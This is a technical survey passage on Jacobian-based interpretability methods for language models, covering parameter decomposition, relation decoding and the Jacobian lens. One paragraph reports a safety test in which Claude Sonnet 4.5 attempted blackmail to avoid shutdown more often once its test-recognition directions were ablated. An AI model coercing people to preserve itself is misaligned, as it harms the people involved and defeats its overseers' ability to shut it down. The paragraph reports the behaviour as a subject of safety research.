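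#### Extending the method

The published method handles one MLP layer at a time and requires a GPT-2-style MLP, while most recent language models use gated MLPs. Farnik and colleagues expect the method to be fairly easy to extend to gated MLPs, and the derivative supports this. A neuron in a SwiGLU layer outputs SiLU(g)·u, where g and u are both linear in the layer's input. By the product rule, its derivative has two terms instead of one, SiLU′(g)·u times the slope of g plus SiLU(g) times the slope of u, so each Jacobian entry still has a short formula. But where SiLU is nearly straight, the output is almost quadratic in a single latent, so the linearity test would have to be repeated for gated MLPs.

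Attention is harder because an output latent can depend on the active latents at every earlier position. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the Jacobian has up to a million entries for each output position instead of 1,024. Attention weights also saturate, so a small slope is weaker evidence that the output doesn't depend on the input.

### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier method also chose units by their Jacobians but didn't allow more units than the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, look for a new set of axes for each layer's activations. The method works backwards from the last layer:

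1. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the activations vary most, drop those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian from this layer to the next on many inputs and stack all the rows into one tall matrix.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of this matrix and use its input directions as the new axes.
4. Drop the axes with singular values near zero, and scale the others by their importance to the next layer.

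For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ vary equally and independently, but the next layer uses only their sum. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA gives no basis for dropping one. Every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of (1, 1), so the decomposition finds one useful direction, along (1, 1), and one with a singular value of zero, along (1, −1), which can be dropped to leave a single axis.

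Bushnaq and colleagues then calculate how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. They use integrated gradients from a zero baseline and take the root mean square over the data. For layers with simple activation functions, they skip the integration and use gradient times input, which is only approximate for GELU.

To measure sparsity, they removed as many of the weakest interactions as possible while keeping the model's performance within a fixed margin. PCA alone served as the baseline:

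| Model | Fewer interactions needed than with PCA? | More interpretable than PCA? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer for modular addition | Attention: in all 5 trained models; MLP: in 3 of 5 | No consistent difference |
| Small image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Yes, in all layers of all 5 models | Yes, for animals versus vehicles |
| TinyStories-1M | Yes, in attention and MLP layers | No |
| GPT-2 small | Slightly, with noisy results | No |

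The result was clearest in the image classifier, where a single direction in each layer carried almost all the information about whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. PCA spread this information over several directions. Setting the activation along the single direction to its average for the correct category raised the model's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which confirms that the model uses this direction.

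In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly encoded a token's position in the text, and a random sample of the others was hard to interpret. With either set of axes, 80% to 95% of the interactions could be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the basic assumption was wrong, because a language model may represent more features than a layer has dimensions. Jacobian sparse autoencoders drop this assumption and find much sparser connections. However, they are also trained directly for sparsity and cover only one MLP layer, so their success doesn't show whether the number of directions was the problem.

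### Selecting weights by gradient attribution

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which divides up a network's weights, whereas latents and new axes divide up its activations. APD treats all the weights as one long vector θ and splits it into components P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which can include weights from any layer. The components should add up to θ, each input should need only a few of them, and each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

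To decide which components an input needs, APD estimates the effect of removing each one. With d outputs f₁ to f_d, the attribution of component c is

A_c = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇_θ fₒ · P_c)² )

This is the usual first-order estimate of the effect of subtracting P_c from θ, taken as a root mean square over the outputs. APD sums the k components with the highest attributions, runs the network with only the summed weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output.

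Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they knew or could infer. One stored five features in two dimensions, and another computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD recovered the expected components with small errors, but often only after extensive tuning. They suggest that the gradient estimate may be one reason, and note that it becomes unreliable when, for example, a softmax saturates.

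Components that span several layers cause the same double counting as the product x₁x₂. In a network with one weight in each of two layers, y = w₂w₁x, removing a component that contains both weights lowers the output by y, but the component's attribution is 2y. By Euler's theorem, if a component makes up an entire bias-free ReLU network with L layers, its attribution is L times its true effect. A ranking by attribution may therefore favour components that span more layers, whether or not they matter more for the input.

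### Replacing attribution with random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed the gradient estimate used in attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) because its errors feed back into training. When a score is wrong, APD selects the wrong component and trains it to perform the computation. This changes the decomposition itself, and nothing later in the procedure corrects it. In attribution patching, by contrast, a researcher can check a suspicious score with one exact run.

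Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts its causal importance g for the current input, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for essential. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, one with g = 0.2 keeps between 20% and 100% of its strength, and one with g = 0 may disappear almost completely. Training requires the network with these random reductions to give the same output as the original. A separate penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high value only if reducing it does harm.

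The method therefore measures the results of real interventions, and it changes many subcomponents at once. In the OR case, where removing either of two parts is harmless but removing both isn't, the random reductions sometimes weaken both together, so training must give at least one of them high importance. Backpropagation still adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions of g, but only in small steps, for which a linear approximation is accurate.

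SPD recovered the five-feature network almost perfectly. The weight vectors it recovered averaged 99% of the correct length, compared with about 90% for APD. SPD also worked on a version with an extra identity matrix in the middle and on a three-layer network. APD had failed on both. SPD's results on the deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing gradient attribution, because SPD also dropped the fixed number k of active components, the simplicity penalty and the full-size components, each of which took as much memory as the network. In the network with 50 neurons, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, while SPD found a single 50-dimensional component. Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's result on a bad choice of k.

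### Adversarial ablation and language models

Random reductions can miss rare but harmful combinations. Suppose the output changes only if two particular subcomponents both fall below 10% of their strength. If both have g = 0, this happens in 1% of random draws, so it barely affects the average training loss. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the most damaging reductions and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

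Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its subcomponents gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders, and were about as interpretable. The method also works on attention layers, where it found computations spread across several heads. As a proof of concept, they used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. They still use gradient attributions to draw graphs of how the subcomponents interact, but errors in these attributions affect only the graphs, not the subcomponents.

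It is less clear how far the method will scale. In a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team considers parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about, but the model they decomposed is smaller than GPT-2 small. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that fully decomposing a large model takes a lot of computing power, which makes it risky. Their alternative is to search only for the components that process chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask, and to put everything else into one large catch-all component. They used it on a four-layer transformer to extract a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

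## Average Jacobians as maps between layers

The Jacobians used to train a sparse autoencoder vary by token, and the gradients in attribution patching vary by prompt. Averaging the Jacobian over multiple inputs instead gives a single matrix that researchers can reuse on new text. Linear relation decoding averages over a few sentences that express the same relation, such as countries and their capitals. The Jacobian lens averages over ordinary text and translates the activations of any layer into words.

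### Average slopes and regression slopes

Unlike a tangent, which is accurate near its base point, an average Jacobian has no base point, so it isn't guaranteed to be accurate in any region. It also lacks the completeness of integrated gradients because it isn't averaged along the line between two particular activations.

Under certain conditions, however, the average slope of a function equals its regression slope, the slope of the straight line that best fits its values. Let h be a random number with density p. Integration by parts gives

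E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h)p(h) dh = −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh

provided that f(h)p(h) goes to zero at both ends. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², p′(h) is −(h − μ)p(h)/σ², so

E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h)

For normally distributed inputs, Stein's lemma equates a function's average derivative with its least-squares slope. For example, a ReLU with a standard normal input has slope 0 half the time and slope 1 the other half, so its average slope is ½, which is also its regression slope. For vectors, the lemma equates the average Jacobian with the regression matrix Cov(f(h), h)·Cov(h)⁻¹.

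The two slopes can be very different for other distributions. Suppose h falls into two narrow clusters, around −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and f jumps from −1 to 1 in a thin band around zero. Nearly all values of h lie where f is flat, so the average slope is almost zero. The regression slope is 0.32, because f is −1 in one cluster and 1 in the other. For a single normal distribution with the same variance, both slopes would be 0.26.

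Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use Stein's lemma in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* to interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximate regression of a model's future outputs on its current activations. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few of them are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. But Yan and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap this creates between the lens and the regression, and they found that the gap shrinks towards the last layer in Qwen3-8B.

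The lemma also assumes that the output depends only on h, but a transformer's output depends on other token positions too. Suppose the output copies a number c from an earlier position, and h is correlated with c. Changing h has no effect on the output, so every Jacobian is zero, but the regression slope isn't zero because h still predicts c. This can happen even if all the variables are Gaussian.

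### Linear relation decoding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether language models retrieve facts with a roughly linear function. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is "trumpet". Let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. The approximation is

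F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is the average of the Jacobians Jᵢ over eight examples of the relation, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. With β = 1, the formula is the average of the eight tangent approximations to F at the points sᵢ.

Hernandez and colleagues needed β above 1 because W underestimated how much F changes from one subject to another. They used 2.25 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation, which removes changes in the length of its input. Plateaus around real activations could also cause it, since the slope near each subject would then be smaller than the average slope between subjects, as in the example with two clusters.

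Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give another reason for a large β. They write the approximation as the average of F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ), which also scales the Jacobian term inside b. At β = 1, the average of F(sᵢ) dominates, and because it doesn't depend on s, the formula returns nearly the same object for every subject. A larger β gives more weight to the differences between subjects.

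#### How many relations are linear

The dataset has 47 relations and over 10,000 facts. Hernandez and colleagues counted the approximation as successful when its top token matched the full model's. In 48% of the relations, it matched the model for most subjects, but it failed almost completely on others. No linear method they tried scored above 6% on the CEOs of companies, although GPT-J itself named 69 of them correctly. The relations with the worst results tended to have names of people or companies as answers.

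A linear regression on the same eight examples did worse than the average Jacobian. Each example gives a regression one pair of vectors but gives the Jacobian method a whole matrix of slopes. Hernandez and colleagues also used an approximate inverse of W to calculate how to change s so that the model would name a different object. For some relations, this worked about as well as inserting another subject's activation.

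A prediction counts as a success if only the first token of the object is right, which makes some relations look better than they are. In Rohweder and colleagues' experiment, the relation between people and their universities included 91 people, and for 54 of them the model's answer was just "University".

Rohweder and colleagues also swapped parts of the formula between relations, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The formula for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its subject term βWs with the one from the formula for largest cities, but none when they used the constant b alone. The constant therefore seems to determine which relation the formula computes, while the subject term supplies the model's information about the country.

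Some relations may look more linear than others because the subject alone already suggests the answer. Rohweder and colleagues averaged Jacobians over the neutral prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation, and checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of linear decoding. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

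### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average over ordinary text instead of a single relation. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

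where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average runs over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards. The computation has three steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, taken from text similar to its training data.
2. For each entry i of the final residual stream, add up its values at all positions and backpropagate from the sum. Tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the gradient at position t contains only effects on t and later.
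3. Average the gradients over positions and passages to get row i of J_ℓ.

Each backward pass gives the same-numbered row of every layer's matrix. The computation takes many passes, but researchers need to do it only once, because the matrices work for any later prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues use the output of the penultimate layer as the target, since including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

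To read an activation h, they apply the matrix, the final normalisation and the unembedding:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The highest-scoring tokens describe the activation. On a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before giving its colour, the lens shows "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", and finally "red".

This readout multiplies the whole activation, rather than a change δ, by the matrix and adds no constant b, so it isn't a Taylor estimate of the final residual stream. In relation decoding, the constant carried most of the information about the question. Omitting it may help the lens show what the activation itself contributes, but also makes the readout a worse prediction of the output.

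#### Sparse decomposition

Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is a vector in the residual stream of layer ℓ. Moving an activation along this vector raises the token's score, to first order and on average. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation can be written as many different combinations of these vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for a sparse combination with non-negative coefficients:

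h ≈ Σ cᵢvᵢ, with all cᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

The set of all such combinations is called the J-space. The decomposition is less repetitive than the ranked list of tokens. If h points exactly along the vector for "dog" and the vector for "dogs" is nearly parallel, both tokens rank highly, but the decomposition needs only "dog".

To choose k, the number of vectors, they added vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, k was usually around 25. The chosen vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

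#### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the chosen item for another. If the activation's component along the two lens vectors is 5 × "soccer" + 0 × "rugby", the swap changes it to 0 × "soccer" + 5 × "rugby" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

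They also computed a vector for each concept without the lens, by subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts from the activation for "Tell me about {concept}". They split this vector into a sparse combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder, then repeated the swap with each part. They counted a swap as successful if the new item entered the model's top five outputs.

| Direction of the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
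|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | – | 88% |
| Sparse component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% |

This is strong evidence that the sparse component contains the directions that matter for naming a concept. It doesn't show that the component has this much influence at its natural size, because Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same length. The sparse component is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. Lens vectors also come from effects on output tokens, so they should be good at changing which word the model outputs.

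A harder test swaps a concept that the model uses but doesn't output. For example, swapping France for China should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reports that the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 of 192 at double strength. The lens vectors also affect later reasoning, then, but much less reliably than they affect a direct report.

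Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in a safety test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. When they removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses that identified the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model reasons in writing before it acts, and removing these directions also makes it harder for the model to write those words. The change in behaviour may therefore come partly from changes in this written reasoning rather than from unspoken thoughts.

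### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which appeared earlier as a zeroth-order jet, is the Jacobian lens with J_ℓ equal to the identity matrix. It assumes that all layers represent concepts in the same directions. The tuned lens trains a matrix and a constant for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

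| Lens | Map from layer ℓ | Finding intermediate concepts | Predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | Second | Second |
| Tuned lens | Ah + c, trained | Worst | Best |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ h | Best | Worst |

The Jacobian lens was best at finding the concept on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On multi-step questions, removing the direction the Jacobian lens gave for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

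The tuned lens tended to skip to the answer, showing "red" from 38% of the way through the model on the Mars prompt. It is trained to use anything in h that predicts the output, including correlations, as in the example where h predicts c without affecting it. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was nearly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant term, which doesn't depend on the input.

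If the conditions of Stein's lemma held closely, averaging Jacobians and fitting a regression would give similar maps. The tuned lens is an imperfect test of this because it minimises a different error and predicts only the next token. Still, the contrast between it and the averaged Jacobian suggests that a derivative contains causal information that a regression misses.

Gurnee and colleagues also varied how they computed the lens. Ten passages were enough to beat both other lenses, and using more brought only modest gains. Even ten passages provide many Jacobians, because a passage of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions, each with its own Jacobian. Freezing the attention pattern in the backward pass sometimes increased the causal effect of the lens vectors, but most other changes made little difference.

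### What averaging removes

Averaging can hide a direction that matters in every context, because its effects can differ between contexts. Suppose that moving an activation along v changes the final residual stream by (2, 0) in half of all contexts and by (−2, 0) in the rest. The average response is zero, so the lens misses v. If the responses are instead (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, while each response has length 2.

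Ostrow and colleagues turn this into an exact decomposition. For a direction v of length 1,

‖Jv‖ = a(v)·ρ_τ(v)·ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average length of the response. The factor ρ_τ is 1 if the response is the same at all later token positions, and it falls towards zero as responses at different positions cancel. ρ_c does the same for different contexts. The lens therefore favours stable information, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes with every word or depends on an unusual instruction, such as "today is opposite day".

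None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v, which fits the finding that the J-space explains little of the variance. On new text, the leading directions of J had more consistent effects than random directions in four open models. This is partly true by construction, since the leading directions maximise the product of the three factors on the text used to compute J. Ostrow and colleagues also found that the average Jacobian's singular values differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians, so the lens is a poor guide to how the model responds on a particular prompt.

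Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each position pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. When they built the lens from only the largest 20%, the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, compared with 18.7 for the ordinary lens. Recall improved on five of six tasks. Keeping only the largest 1% made the lens worse than the ordinary one, so the smaller Jacobians aren't all noise.

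Another possible remedy is to average over smaller groups of activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) divides each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned or chosen weights, some of which can be negative.

### Single tokens and early layers

The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. If the model represents photosynthesis, the readout shows "phot". The readout is also an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear together without any indication of how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret some readouts at all.

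For longer words, they developed the template lens. They collected activations from passages that stop just before a word w and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average activation before w, μ and Σ are the overall mean and covariance, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Stein's lemma motivates this formula. If g(h) is the probability that w comes next, the average gradient of g is Σ⁻¹E[g(h)(h − μ)] for Gaussian activations, and the expectation is proportional to μ_w − μ.

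The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse for longer words. But the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This is further evidence that regression can't simply replace the average Jacobian.

In roughly the first third of the model, Jacobian lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation because the errors they measure are largest in these layers. But their estimate of the total error is hard to interpret because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between slopes.

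### Replications on open models

Other researchers have reproduced the basic readout since July 2026. *J-Space* tried the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models easily overshot unless they changed fewer layers.

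*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on facts that the model Minerva-7B represents but doesn't state. In the early layers, six prompts gave a detection only with the Jacobian lens and four only with the logit lens, which looks like noise. In the middle layers, four prompts gave a detection only with the Jacobian lens and none only with the logit lens. That agrees with the original results, but if the lenses were equally good, all four prompts would favor the Jacobian lens by chance one time in 16. The causal evidence was stronger. Changing activations along the lens direction corrected the model's output in 11 cases, while changing them along control directions, including a random one, corrected none.

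*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the lens to Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a recurrent state instead of using attention. Computing the average Jacobian requires only derivatives, so the method applies directly to the residual stream.
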